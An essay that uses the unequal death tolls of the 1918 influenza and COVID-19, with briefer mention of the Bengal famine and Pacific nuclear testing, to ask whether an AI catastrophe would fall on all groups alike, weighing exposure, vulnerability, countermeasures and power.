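# Unequal deaths and losses in past catastrophes, and what they suggest about an AI disaster

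## The claim that a catastrophe falls on everyone alike, and how to test it

A global catastrophe seriously damages human life or welfare across much of the world but leaves survivors who may recover. Extinction is the death of all humans. Writers on both subjects often speak of a threat to "humanity", a word that doesn't specify how the deaths would be divided between rich and poor, old and young, or the citizens of powerful states and everybody else. Extinction is the only outcome in which everyone's chance of dying is the same. In a lesser catastrophe, some groups can die at several times the rate of others, as happened in many past disasters. People who think about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the deaths in a large disaster caused by AI would be as unequal.

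Researchers don't agree on how bad a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, set the threshold at the loss of at least 10% of the world's population and admit that the figure is arbitrary. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, list other thresholds, from 10 million deaths to a quarter of humanity. Neither the 1918 influenza nor COVID-19 meets the 10% threshold. The influenza killed at most 5.4% of the people then alive. Stauffer and colleagues put COVID-19's toll at around 0.1%, though the top of their own range, 20 million deaths, is about 0.25%. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, apply the 10% to people affected instead of people killed, which lets them count the 1918 influenza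 as a catastrophe. Their looser definition suits a study of who dies, because the strict one excludes almost every past disaster. The only events Sundaram and Mani can name that meet it are the Black Death and a much-contested prehistoric population collapse.

The term "existential risk" covers more than extinction. Stauffer and colleagues include the irreversible collapse of society, and Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Both outcomes leave people alive, and under a permanent tyranny the rulers would fare better than their subjects. An AI disaster could therefore be existential in the technical sense and still harm some people far more than others.

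### Two claims about AI

Addy (2022), in *Why does no one care about AI?*, put that question to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. One commenter answered that concern about a threat depends on whom it hurts, and that natural disasters strike everyone more or less equally, while AI mostly harms underprivileged people, who have few ways of raising an alarm. Someone replied that no argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) concludes that the poor would suffer most. According to this reply, a misaligned AGI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would endanger every human being, and privilege would help as little as in a full-scale nuclear war. The first commenter responded that every transformative technology so far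 had done more harm to people lower on the social ladder, but allowed that extinction might be the exception.

If the reply is right, nobody has a greater stake than anyone else in preventing an AI catastrophe, because a farmer in Malawi and a banker in Zurich stand to lose the same thing. According to the same reply, however, pandemics and climate change hurt the poor most, so the claim needs a reason why AI would be different.

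The opposite case had appeared a year earlier in Singh and Vale's *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. It was the entry on existential risk in *A New AI Lexicon* (2021), an essay series from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI. They complain that the usual picture, a superintelligent machine that turns on humanity, reflects the preoccupations of rich countries. The danger of a hazard also depends on how exposed and vulnerable a society is, which varies between societies. A hazard far too small to end the human race could still be ruinous for particular populations. Singh and Vale think such hazards are already at work in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which differ greatly from one another.

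Singh and Vale give three kinds of example. Armies from the global North use partly autonomous weapons in the Middle East and Africa. Automation threatens offshore jobs, such as call-centre work in the Philippines, on which some Southern countries with thin safety nets rely. Mining for AI hardware and dumping electronic waste cause damage where environmental protection is weakest. Singh and Vale conclude that these risks are "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that worry writers on superintelligence.

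The essay gives too little evidence for that conclusion. It includes no death tolls for its examples and no measured comparison of North and South, and its 2012 source on civilian casualties concerns drones flown by human operators. The essay's more modest claim, that equal harm is not the default, is easier to defend. Anyone who expects equal harm has to explain why differences in exposure and vulnerability would stop mattering.

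That point rests on Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, who borrowed a formula from disaster research and applied it to the end of the world:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues define a hazard as what kills us, vulnerability as how we die, and exposure as where the two meet. An earthquake is a risk only where buildings or institutions stand in an earthquake zone and would fail in a quake. The same reasoning suggests that a brittle civilisation could collapse after a shock that a sturdier one would survive, which is why the paper is titled "Governing Boring Apocalypses".

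Singh and Vale apply the formula to separate populations, whereas the 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues is about the weaknesses of humanity as a whole and mentions global inequality only in passing, as one of several trends that increase exposure. Applying it this way is reasonable, since disaster researchers routinely do so, but the 2018 paper contains no evidence that the South is more at risk. Liu and colleagues also concede that vulnerability and exposure may hardly matter for a few hazards of enormous size, which supports the view that a catastrophe falls on everyone alike. Their examples are a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable and the shutdown of a universe that turns out to be a simulation. They do not include superintelligence in that list, although they accept that it could be enough on its own to destroy humanity. Much of the disagreement about AI is over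 whether it belongs there.

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) repeat the complaint that debate about AGI treats its social impact as the same for all populations. They expect exclusion more than violence. In their forecast, once AI systems allocate credit, insurance and contracts, people whose work leaves no verifiable digital record lose access to all three, and then leave even fewer records. The forecast is about livelihoods and has no mortality data behind it. It is still a useful caution against relying on national averages, which would miss part of the divide if, as they expect, the elites of poor countries stay connected while the poor drop out. Abungu and co-authors have taken the argument further on the Global South, and Émile Torres has done so on elites and extinction.

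The forum commenter was defending a claim about extinction, and Singh and Vale were describing harms already under way, so they could both be right. We can learn something from the historical record about the case in between, a disaster that kills a great many people and leaves a great many alive.

### Where harm becomes unequal

Blumenshine, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *Pandemic Influenza Planning in the United States from a Health Disparities Perspective*, tried to predict how the next pandemic would hurt some Americans more than others. They looked at differences in people's chances of being exposed to the virus, of falling ill if exposed, and of getting timely treatment if ill. With slight changes, these stages also apply to hazards other than disease, as exposure, vulnerability and access to countermeasures. Power over decisions can be added as a fourth stage, which shapes the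 other three.

Exposure is how far a group comes into contact with the hazard or depends on what the hazard damages. Low-paid workers often cannot stay at home during an epidemic, and Blumenshine and colleagues noted that people from low-income and minority households made up 63% of public transport users. Exposure seems to have been the main source of unequal harm in the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Factors Associated with Health Inequalities in Infectious Disease Pandemics Predating COVID-19*, a review of 16 American studies, 14 of them on that pandemic, attributed the disparities more to contact with the virus than to susceptibility or access to care. But the poor are not always exposed first. *Waves of inequality*, a Swedish study of intensive care, found that COVID-19 initially reached the upper middle class more than others, through Alpine ski resorts. Disadvantage became the greater source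 of exposure once the virus was circulating in Sweden.

Vulnerability is how badly a given exposure hurts a group. For influenza it depends on factors such as age, nutrition, smoking and heart or lung disease, several of which vary with income. Blumenshine and colleagues noted that a new virus might not endanger the same people as seasonal flu, and could say only that planners could reasonably assume it would. With other hazards, a group may be vulnerable because its families have no savings or its state cannot deliver aid.

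A countermeasure is anything that reduces the harm once the hazard exists, such as a vaccine, food relief, an evacuation or a software fix. Before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the authorities told residents to leave, but planners had apparently not considered how many poor residents had no car. Although the evacuation succeeded overall, people with low incomes suffered a disproportionate share of the deaths and injuries. Even a sensible improvement can increase inequality. Blumenshine and colleagues warned that distributing vaccine through private pharmacies to spare crowded hospitals would favour neighbourhoods that had pharmacies.

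The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan developed the theory of fundamental causes, which holds that money, knowledge, prestige and useful connections protect people against whatever happens to be killing them at the time. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* infers that gaps in mortality should be widest for preventable deaths and narrowest where resources give no advantage. Inequality should therefore rise while a new remedy is scarce and fall later. *Amplified effect of social vulnerability on health inequality regarding COVID-19 mortality* found roughly this sequence in the United States in 2021, when vaccination added to the existing inequality and the additional gap tended to shrink after September, although changing virus variants may have contributed. For an AI disaster, the theory raises the question of whether wealth, connections or citizenship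 would protect anyone.

People also differ in their power over decisions, including who creates the hazard, who writes the emergency plan and whose losses count as acceptable. Blumenshine and colleagues observed that official advice in the United States left financial help for poor people who could not work during a pandemic largely to religious and community groups, and they wanted disadvantaged communities to take part in the planning. For AI, the best evidence is a survey of opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 272 experts over three rounds about 24 kinds of risk. The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and placed most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. By this judgment, the people who can reduce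 the danger are mostly not the ones who would bear it. The survey grouped people by role, so it does not show differences by income or nationality. On geography, Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain contributed to 64.8% of the academic literature on existential risk, and authors in Africa to 1.1%.

Small gaps in risk between groups multiply at successive steps. Suppose one group is 1.5 times as likely as another to catch a disease, 1.5 times as likely to become gravely ill if infected, and 1.5 times as likely to then die for lack of treatment. Its death rate will be about 3.4 times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Gaps can also offset each other, as when a disease reaches a rich country first but patients there get better treatment.

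### Measuring who died

Comparing groups starts with counting the dead, and one measure is excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would be expected had the event not happened. If a city would normally have 10,000 deaths in a year and records 13,000, it has 3,000 excess deaths, whatever causes are listed on the death certificates. The measure includes people whose illness was never diagnosed and people who died because hospitals were full. It requires a good estimate of the normal number of deaths, and poor countries often lack the death records needed to make one, so the figures tend to be least reliable where the toll may be worst.

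A rate ratio is one group's death rate divided by another's. A ratio of 2 means that the first group died at twice the rate of the second, whether the rates were 2 and 1 per 100,000 or 20% and 10%. In very deadly events the ratio cannot be large, because no group's death rate can exceed 100%. If half of the better-protected group dies, no other group can have a ratio above 2, and if 90% of it dies, the limit is 1.11. If 90% of one group and 99% of another die, the rate ratio is only 1.1, even though members of the first group were ten times as likely to survive.

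Differences in age cause the most trouble. Suppose a disease mostly kills the old. In a rich country, 20% of people are over 65, and the disease kills 5% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. In a poor country, only 3% are over 65, and the disease is twice as deadly at every age as in the rich country.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 3% |
| Death rate over 65 | 5% | 10% |
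| Death rate among the rest | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall death rate | 1.08% | 0.49% |

The rich country's overall death rate is 20% of 5% plus 80% of 0.1%, or 1.08%. The poor country's is 3% of 10% plus 97% of 0.2%, or 0.49%. The poor country had less than half as many deaths per head, a rate ratio of 0.46, although each person there was twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in the rich country.

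An age-standardised rate removes the distortion by recalculating death rates as if the groups compared had the same mix of ages. If the poor country had the rich country's mix, its rate would be 20% of 10% plus 80% of 0.2%, which is 2.16%, exactly double the rich country's rate. With real diseases, the gap usually differs from one age to another, so the result depends partly on which mix of ages the researcher chooses as the standard. The crude rate is still correct, but it measures what share of its people a country lost, while the standardised rate measures how dangerous it was to live there at a given age. Claims that COVID-19 spared poor countries, or did not, often depend on which of the two rates the writer has in mind.

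### The four cases

Different steps matter most in the 1918 influenza, COVID-19, the Bengal famine of 1943 and nuclear testing in the Pacific. Doctors in 1918 had no effective vaccine and no antibiotics, so medicine could give the rich only a limited advantage, and the theory of fundamental causes would predict fairly narrow gaps between rich and poor. With COVID-19, effective vaccines arrived within a year and governments competed for them. In the Bengal famine, under a colonial government at war, survival depended on who could still obtain food. In the Pacific, the United States, Britain and France chose where to explode their weapons, and the islanders who lived nearby had little say. Of the four cases, this one most resembles a dangerous technology controlled by a few powerful developers.

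Only the two pandemics killed people worldwide. The Bengal famine and the Pacific tests arose from a world war and a global rivalry, but the harm they did was regional. They can show how power directs harm towards particular people, but not how deaths would be distributed if the whole world were in danger. Anyone would also expect both to harm people unequally, so using them to prove that catastrophes in general fall unevenly would mean picking cases that fit the conclusion. The evidence for that general claim has to come from the pandemics, and even the 1918 influenza left more than nine in ten people alive.

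## The 1918 influenza

From about 1970 to the 1990s, historians of the 1918 influenza generally held that the disease was "socially neutral", meaning that it infected and killed rich and poor at the same rate. They reasoned that such a contagious virus must have reached everybody. It did spread widely. *1918 Influenza* (Taubenberger and Morens, 2006) estimates that about 500 million people, a third of the world's population, fell ill, and that about 50 million died, possibly as many as 100 million. The historians could also point to famous victims such as the king of Spain, who caught the disease, and Prince Erik of Sweden, who died of it at 29.

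Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg (2021) point out in *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* that this evidence was weak. The historians mostly described figures for whole populations, without statistical models that could separate the effect of wealth from that of age or place. A king's illness shows that rank did not keep the virus out, but not that kings were as likely to fall ill as labourers. The idea has survived, and in 2020 Madonna called COVID-19 "the great equalizer".

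House-to-house surveys from the time, several of which Mamelund (2018) describes in *1918 pandemic morbidity*, gave the neutral view somewhat better support. In Boston, investigators found as much illness in well-to-do districts as in poor ones, although they found more in crowded homes. In England, people in crowded homes were more likely to fall ill in only two of the five cities surveyed. A survey of nine American cities contradicted the neutral view by finding that poorer people fell ill more often, even after adjusting for age, sex and race. Later writers tended to cite the Boston and English surveys and conclude that illness had nothing to do with class. But these surveys measured illness, and death rates can differ between classes even when infection rates do not.

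### Differences between countries

Murray, Lopez and colleagues gathered death registers from places that kept good ones between 1915 and 1923 (*Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, 2006). They estimated excess deaths by subtracting the average death rate for the years before and after the pandemic from the rate during it (Minkel, *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People*). The data covered 27 countries, 24 American states and nine Indian provinces (CIDRAP News, *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*, 2006).

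Excess mortality varied more than 30-fold, from 0.25% of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8% in the Central Provinces and Berar, in British India. These extremes are a state and a province, although people often quote the gap as one between countries. Minkel puts Denmark's figure at 0.2%, which would make the gap almost 40-fold.

Murray and colleagues then used regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with others, to see whether income per head and distance from the equator predicted the death rate. Distance from the equator made no significant difference, but a place with 10% more income per head had a death rate 9% to 10% lower. At that rate, a place twice as rich as another would have about half the death rate.

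Income explained about half of the variance in mortality between places, which Murray thought very surprising for a single variable. Two places with the same income could still have had very different death rates. Some of the apparent effect of income may also be due to things that usually accompany it. Murray and colleagues thought income must have affected mortality mostly through nutrition, other illnesses, conditions in poor communities and basic nursing care, but they could not separate these with their data. They also could not tell whether people in poor places caught the disease more often or died more often once they had it. Few poor countries kept reliable registers in 1918, so the evidence on poor places probably relies heavily on data from India.

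Murray and colleagues also estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed 62 million people (range 51 to 81 million), 96% of them in the developing world. South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would each have suffered nearly a third of the deaths, and rich countries 4%. Because more than four in five people lived in developing countries in 2004, even equal death rates would have put over 80% of the deaths there.

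Two critics thought the forecast was too optimistic about rich countries. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson noted that it gave them a death rate only a third of what they had suffered in 1918, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". Michael Osterholm, who directed the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News, argued that wealth creates its own vulnerabilities. Rich economies rely on just-in-time deliveries, their hospitals have almost no spare beds, and about 80% of their pharmaceutical products came from abroad. Subsistence farmers might cope better with a food shortage. Osterholm had no mortality data to support this argument, and the 1918 registers cannot test it because they come from economies that were organised differently. His objection does show that a regression on past deaths can miss a danger that developed later.

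### Differences within countries

Within a single country or city, the gap between rich and poor was much smaller. *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics* (D'Adamo, Schnake-Mahl and colleagues, 2022) reviews 29 articles, including Mamelund's earlier study of Kristiania (now Oslo), where the death rate was 49% higher in the deprived social class than in the advantaged one. A family's apartment size and parish seem to have mattered more than the breadwinner's occupation, which did not significantly predict death in its own right. In Sweden (which the review mislabels as Norway), low-skilled workers had the highest excess mortality, above even the unskilled, so mortality did not fall steadily as social class rose. American cities with the most illiterate residents had 21 more excess deaths per 10,000 people than those with the fewest. The pandemic killed about 70 in every 10,000 Americans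 overall.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Chicago. Researchers matched the home locations of 7,971 people who died of influenza or pneumonia during seven weeks in the autumn of 1918 with census data for 496 small districts. Mortality rose by about 32% for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of residents who could not read, after adjustment for age, population density, home ownership and unemployment. It fell by about 34% for every ten-point rise in home ownership. Both results are consistent with poverty increasing the risk of death, but mortality also fell by about 20% for every ten-point rise in unemployment, which is not. Because the data compare districts rather than individuals, they cannot show that the residents who could not read were the ones who died. Another study of the city, *Lessons (Not) Learned*, found the highest death rates in neighbourhoods near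 industrial areas, whether the residents were white, immigrant or Black.

Mamelund and colleagues (2021) combined results of this sort in a meta-analysis, which averages the findings of many studies. They used 46 estimates from 35 studies to compare people of the lowest socioeconomic status with those of the highest, and found a pooled odds ratio of 1.4 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.7). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. When an event is rare, as dying of influenza is in most countries, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the rate ratio.

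The figure of 1.4 combines results from the 1918 and 2009 pandemics, which were similar when analysed separately. It also combines infection, hospital admission and death, so it does not mean that the poor died at 1.4 times the rate of the rich in 1918. Mamelund and colleagues had expected the gap to widen as the outcome became more serious, but the few studies that compared patients in intensive care, or patients who died, with other hospital patients found no significant link with socioeconomic status. The studies behind this figure varied too much for the usual check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. If such a bias exists, the true average is probably lower.

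The gap within countries is much smaller than the gap between them partly because of how the two figures are calculated. The 30-fold figure compares the extremes among about 60 places, the worst-hit and the least affected, while the 1.4 is an average. The meta-analysis also includes infections. Infection rates cannot exceed 100%, which limits the ratio between them when a large share of the population falls ill.

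The studies also cover a narrow range of incomes. All the research D'Adamo and colleagues found on socioeconomic status in 1918 comes from the United States, Scandinavia or New Zealand. A poor family in Chicago was far better off than a poor family in central India, and none of these studies compared rich and poor Indians.

But a narrower range of incomes cannot be the whole explanation. If mortality had also been inversely proportional to income within cities, a family with three times its neighbour's income would have had a third of the neighbour's risk of dying. The city studies found nothing close to that. National income was probably a proxy for conditions that the poor of a rich country partly shared with their wealthier neighbours, such as a reliable food supply, better sanitation and less chronic disease. A rich family in Kristiania could buy more space and better nursing but little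 effective medicine, so the modest class gap there fits the theory of fundamental causes. The gap between countries suggests that vulnerability can still be extremely unequal before anyone receives medical care.

### Places and groups that broke the pattern

Crowding is one of the most plausible ways for poverty to spread influenza. In *Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918*, Summers, Wilson and colleagues (2010) found that crowding and bad ventilation raised the risk of death on board. Yet a study of 305 administrative areas in England and Wales, included in the review by Mamelund and colleagues, found no link between death rates and the number of people per acre, per dwelling or per room. Averages for whole areas may hide differences between households, but this is a large study of deaths and it does not support the usual account of crowding.

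In Bergen, Norway, the people most likely to fall ill changed from one wave of the pandemic to the next. Nurses interviewed households covering 10,633 people about all three waves. Mamelund used the number of rooms in a home to measure socioeconomic status.

| Rooms in home | Ill, July–September 1918 | Ill, October–December 1918 | Ill, January–March 1919 | Ill in any wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26.9% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 45.4% |
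| Two | 31.3% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 48.1% |
| Three | 20.4% | 17.8% | 11.9% | 42.8% |
| Four or more | 20.2% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 42.9% |

Residents of small homes had the most illness in the summer, while residents of homes with four or more rooms had the most in the autumn. Mamelund suggests that many better-off families were away on holiday in the summer and returned without the immunity that poorer families had acquired. The figures for the second and third waves leave out most people who had already been ill. Over the whole pandemic, illness rates were similar, at 46.8% for homes with one or two rooms and 42.9% for larger ones.

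Mamelund reports the Bergen reversal as significant only at the lenient 10% level. This seems to understate the evidence, since a standard test of the difference between the smallest and largest homes, applied to the published counts, gives a z-score (a measure of how far a result lies from chance) of about 3.9, against 1.46 in the paper. But the standard test overstates it, because it treats members of a household as independent, and people who live together infect one another. A more serious limitation is that the survey recorded only 72 deaths, too few to show who died in the autumn wave, which was the deadliest. The reversal was also not universal, since in the nine American cities the poor still had more illness than the rich that autumn.

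The experience of Black Americans is harder to reconcile with the expected pattern. They had worse housing and medical care than white Americans. *Racial Disparities in Mortality During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Eiermann, Wrigley-Field and colleagues, 2022) examined death records from 70 American cities, where the population recorded as non-White was overwhelmingly Black. In the median city, the non-White death rate from influenza and pneumonia was 2.33 times the White rate in 1910–1917, but only 1.35 times in 1918. The drop in this ratio was very similar from city to city.

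In the 20 cities for which Eiermann and colleagues had figures by age, the pandemic raised the death rate among people aged 10 to 39 by almost the same amount in the non-White and White populations. Deaths per 100,000 rose from 156 to 732 in the non-White population, an increase of 576, and from 42 to 627 in the White population, an increase of 585. The gap between the two groups therefore stayed about the same size as before the pandemic. Among children under ten, the death rate rose about twice as much in the non-White population (by 681 per 100,000) as in the White population (by 340).

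Black Americans also seem to have fallen ill less often. *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States* (Økland and Mamelund, 2019) reviewed 13 studies based on army, insurance, survey and official records. In each of seven surveyed localities, white residents reported more influenza than Black residents. At Camp A.A. Humphreys in Virginia, where white soldiers slept in barracks and Black soldiers in tents, 17.7% of the white soldiers and 7.6% of the Black soldiers caught influenza. Once ill, however, Black patients were generally more likely to die. During the worst months, the lower rate of illness outweighed this higher risk of death, at least among young adults. Among insurance policyholders aged 25 to 29, excess mortality in October and November was 1.6 to 1.9 times as high for white people as for Black people. By December, Black policyholders were again dying at the higher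 rate.

Nobody has established why the gap narrowed. The historian Alfred Crosby proposed that Black communities were more exposed to a mild wave in the spring of 1918 and so gained some immunity, as the poor of Bergen may have done in the summer. Eiermann and colleagues found little evidence for this, though they had to infer spring infections from spring deaths. They also could not explain the narrowing by segregation or by closures of schools and theatres.

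They could not rule out an explanation involving an earlier pandemic, in 1890. A person's first influenza infection can shape the immune response to later ones. If the 1890 virus was of a very different type, people who caught it as small children may have responded badly to the 1918 virus. *Age-Specific Mortality During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Gagnon, Miller and colleagues, 2013) found that deaths in Canada and the United States peaked at age 28, among people born around 1890. Many Black city-dwellers had grown up in the rural South, where fewer children would have caught the 1890 virus. If this explanation is right, their isolation in childhood happened to protect them in 1918. But some researchers think a coronavirus caused the 1890 pandemic, in which case the explanation fails.

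Poor records may account for some of the difference in illness. Surveyors relied on what families told them and may have undersampled Black neighbourhoods. Most Southern states did not yet belong to the national death registration system. Insurance records covered only policyholders, which probably excluded the poorest people. The narrowing in city death records is harder to dismiss, because it held up when Eiermann and colleagues estimated the populations differently.

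### Healthy and frail young adults

Influenza usually kills the very young and the very old, but in 1918 nearly half of the dead were between 20 and 40. Steele, Tilstra and colleagues (2026), in *Age-specific mortality patterns across influenza pandemics*, found a peak of excess deaths among young adults in every population they examined for 1918, nearly all of them European. They found no such peak in any population for the pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009. Many doctors also said that the disease killed strong young people as readily as weak ones. One doctor at a naval hospital in Philadelphia described most of the patients as "in unusually good physical condition".

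If the 1918 influenza killed healthy people as readily as frail ones, as was believed, then health no longer gave its usual protection, and one of the main ways poverty leads to early death had disappeared. *Frailty and survival in the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Wissler and DeWitte, 2023) tested this belief on the shin bones of 369 adults in a Cleveland museum, 81 of whom had died during the pandemic and 288 before it. Infection, injury and other stresses can make new bone grow on the surface of the shin, and the study treated growth that was still active at death as a sign of frailty. During the pandemic, the estimated hazard of death was 2.76 times as high for people with active growths as for people whose growths were partly healed.

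Wissler and DeWitte conclude that healthy people were less likely to die than frail ones. Their data suggest this but are far from proving it. Only five of the people who died during the pandemic had active growths. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 8.08, which includes 1, or no difference, and the result counts as significant only because they set the threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%. The study includes only people who died, so it can't compare them with survivors. The pandemic group also includes people who died of other natural causes in those months. Most of the skeletons belonged to poor people whose bodies nobody had claimed, so the study mainly compares frail poor people with healthier poor people.

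Better support comes from Norway, where earlier research found that people with tuberculosis or disabilities were more likely to die of the influenza. The doctors had only their impressions from seeing far more young people die than usual, and young people are usually healthy. Frailty probably still raised the risk of death in 1918, but mattered less than in a normal year. The skeletons are consistent with this, since people with fully healed growths also died younger during the pandemic, at a median age of 38.5 instead of 45.

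Wissler and DeWitte also mention research on the Black Death in London, which killed perhaps 30% to 50% of the population. People with growths on their shins were about 50% more likely to die in it than people without them, so even at that level of mortality, who died seems not to have been entirely random.

### The two Samoas

The widest gap in death rates was between neighbouring islands in the South Pacific. Western Samoa, which New Zealand administered, lost between 19% and 22% of its people, the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic. American Samoa, which the United States Navy governed, had about 8,000 inhabitants and recorded no deaths from influenza. Differences in income can hardly explain this gap.

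*Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) attributes most of the difference between American and Western Samoa to quarantine. From 23 November 1918, American Samoa kept passengers and crew under observation for five days before they could land, and the virus did not arrive until 1920. In Western Samoa it spread rapidly, and shortages of food and medical help made the outbreak worse. Once the virus arrived, the islanders' vulnerability affected how many died, as it did elsewhere in the Pacific. According to *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region*, Indigenous Hawaiians died at four times the rate of other residents of Hawaii, and some Aboriginal communities in Australia lost half their members.

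The quarantine had to be strict because people can pass on influenza a day or two before they feel unwell. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who had no symptoms, and the disease got in. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* recounts that Alaska's government had warning too, but a health officer at Cape Nome lifted the quarantine on a steamship early because nobody on board looked ill. Tasmania imposed a full seven-day quarantine, delayed the virus until August 1919 and lost 0.81 people per 1,000, against 7.4 in New Zealand, which had no systematic border control.

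Keeping the virus out for a time does not fully explain why so few people died when it came. McLeod and colleagues suggest that it may have become milder by then, but they lack good evidence for this. They also could not adjust for differences between the islands in poverty, crowding or earlier immunity. The two Samoas are still about as close to a controlled comparison as the pandemic offers. Foreign governments ruled Samoans in both territories and decided which ships could land.

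## Deaths from COVID-19

Official counts of COVID-19 deaths made rich countries look worst hit. *Date of introduction and epidemiologic patterns*, a study of the epidemic in Mogadishu, reports that by September 2021 confirmed deaths had passed one or two per 1,000 people in several European countries, the United States and parts of Latin America. In most of Africa the rate was ten to a hundred times lower. These counts fitted neither of two views that Mamelund and colleagues recount: Madonna's, in March 2020, that COVID-19 was "the great equalizer", and her fans', soon after, that the poor were suffering most.

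A death enters the official count only if somebody tests the patient and a doctor records the cause. Much of the world lacks the means to do either. Of the 61 million people who died of any cause in 2023, only about 12 million have a usable cause of death on record, according to the World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026). Estimates of excess deaths avoid this problem because they require only the total number of deaths, not their causes.

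### Excess deaths in rich and poor countries

Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported. Middle-income countries had 81% of the excess deaths, high-income countries 15% and low-income countries 4%, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022). High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people, so their rate of excess deaths was roughly average, although they had the highest rate of reported deaths.

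The Global Burden of Disease study, a rival project based at the University of Washington, reached a similar total. Its 2024 paper, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, estimated 5.89 million excess deaths in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021. The region combining central and eastern Europe with central Asia had the highest rate, at about 270 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year, followed by Latin America and the Caribbean at 199. High-income countries had a rate of 90. South-East Asia, East Asia and Oceania, grouped together without their high-income countries, had the lowest rate, at 24. Bulgaria had the highest rate of any country, while Mongolia, Japan, New Zealand and four others had fewer deaths than normal. National income predicted the crude death rate poorly at both ends of the scale.

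The newest revision, in WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), covers 2020 to 2023 and estimates 22.1 million excess deaths (95% interval 20.6 to 23.6 million), compared with 7.0 million reported deaths. High-income countries account for 24% of the excess deaths, up from 15%. Some of that rise reflects the two added years, but some is probably due to Russia's reclassification. The revision uses the World Bank's income groups for 2026, which count Russia as high-income, and Russia had 1.07 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

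Adjusting for age changes the ranking more than any of these revisions does. In 2020 high-income countries had the highest crude rate of excess deaths. In 2021 high-income and lower-middle-income countries shared the highest crude rate, at around 150 excess deaths per 100,000, and the rate in low-income countries stayed well below that. When WHO standardised for age, the rates fell for high-income and upper-middle-income countries and rose considerably for lower-middle-income and low-income countries. WHO's South-East Asia Region, which includes India, had the highest age-standardised rate of any region in 2021.

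Some of the largest gaps had little to do with wealth. In 2021, men's age-standardised excess death rate was 144 per 100,000, one and a half times women's rate of 96. WHO suggests the gap came from differences in immune response, prior illness, work and willingness to seek care, but does not say how much each contributed.

### Estimating deaths that nobody registered

Msemburi and colleagues estimated how many deaths each country would normally have had, in most cases by projecting forward from its 2015–2019 records. Comparing that number with actual deaths was simple where a government published monthly totals, but only 100 of WHO's 194 member states did. Such data existed for 51 of 53 countries in Europe and 6 of 47 in the African region.

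For a few countries, including India, the team scaled up figures from some states or cities. If a state normally has 10% of a country's deaths, the national total should be about ten times the state's, provided the pandemic did not change that share. For countries with no totals at all, the team used regression. They measured how excess deaths in other countries varied with the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that were positive, the strictness of lockdowns, temperature, and past rates of heart disease and diabetes. They applied those relationships to the countries without data.

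That regression also uses whether a country is high-income as a predictor. Where no one counted the dead, part of any difference between rich and poor countries therefore comes from the model's assumptions about them. This matters most for the poorest group, because WHO's 2026 revision had no adequate death totals from any low-income country. Their high age-standardised rates are predicted from other countries' experience.

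The uncertainty is large even where some data exist. India's estimate is 4.74 million excess deaths, almost a third of the world total, with an interval from 3.31 to 6.45 million. The width of that interval is more than three times the American toll of 932,000. The baseline can also be wrong in countries with excellent records. The team first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany, then cut the figure to 122,000 after finding that their curve underestimated normal deaths.

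Teams using much the same records have estimated between 14.8 and 19.8 million excess deaths for 2020–21, and *Impact of COVID-19 on mortality in coastal Kenya* attributes much of the disagreement to Africa. In sub-Saharan Africa, only South Africa supplied national death data to these models. The Global Burden of Disease team first estimated 18.2 million in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* and later lowered the figure to 15.9 million. Msemburi and colleagues called that team's earlier method "unprincipled and not transparent" and doubted its error margins. Each team's 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within its own model, and the intervals for 14.8 and 18.2 million do not overlap.

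### The risk of death once infected

A country can have few deaths because few people caught the virus or because few of those who caught it died. Researchers separate the two with the infection–fatality ratio (IFR), the share of infected people who die. They estimate the number of infections from surveys that test blood for antibodies, which reveal past infections that nobody diagnosed.
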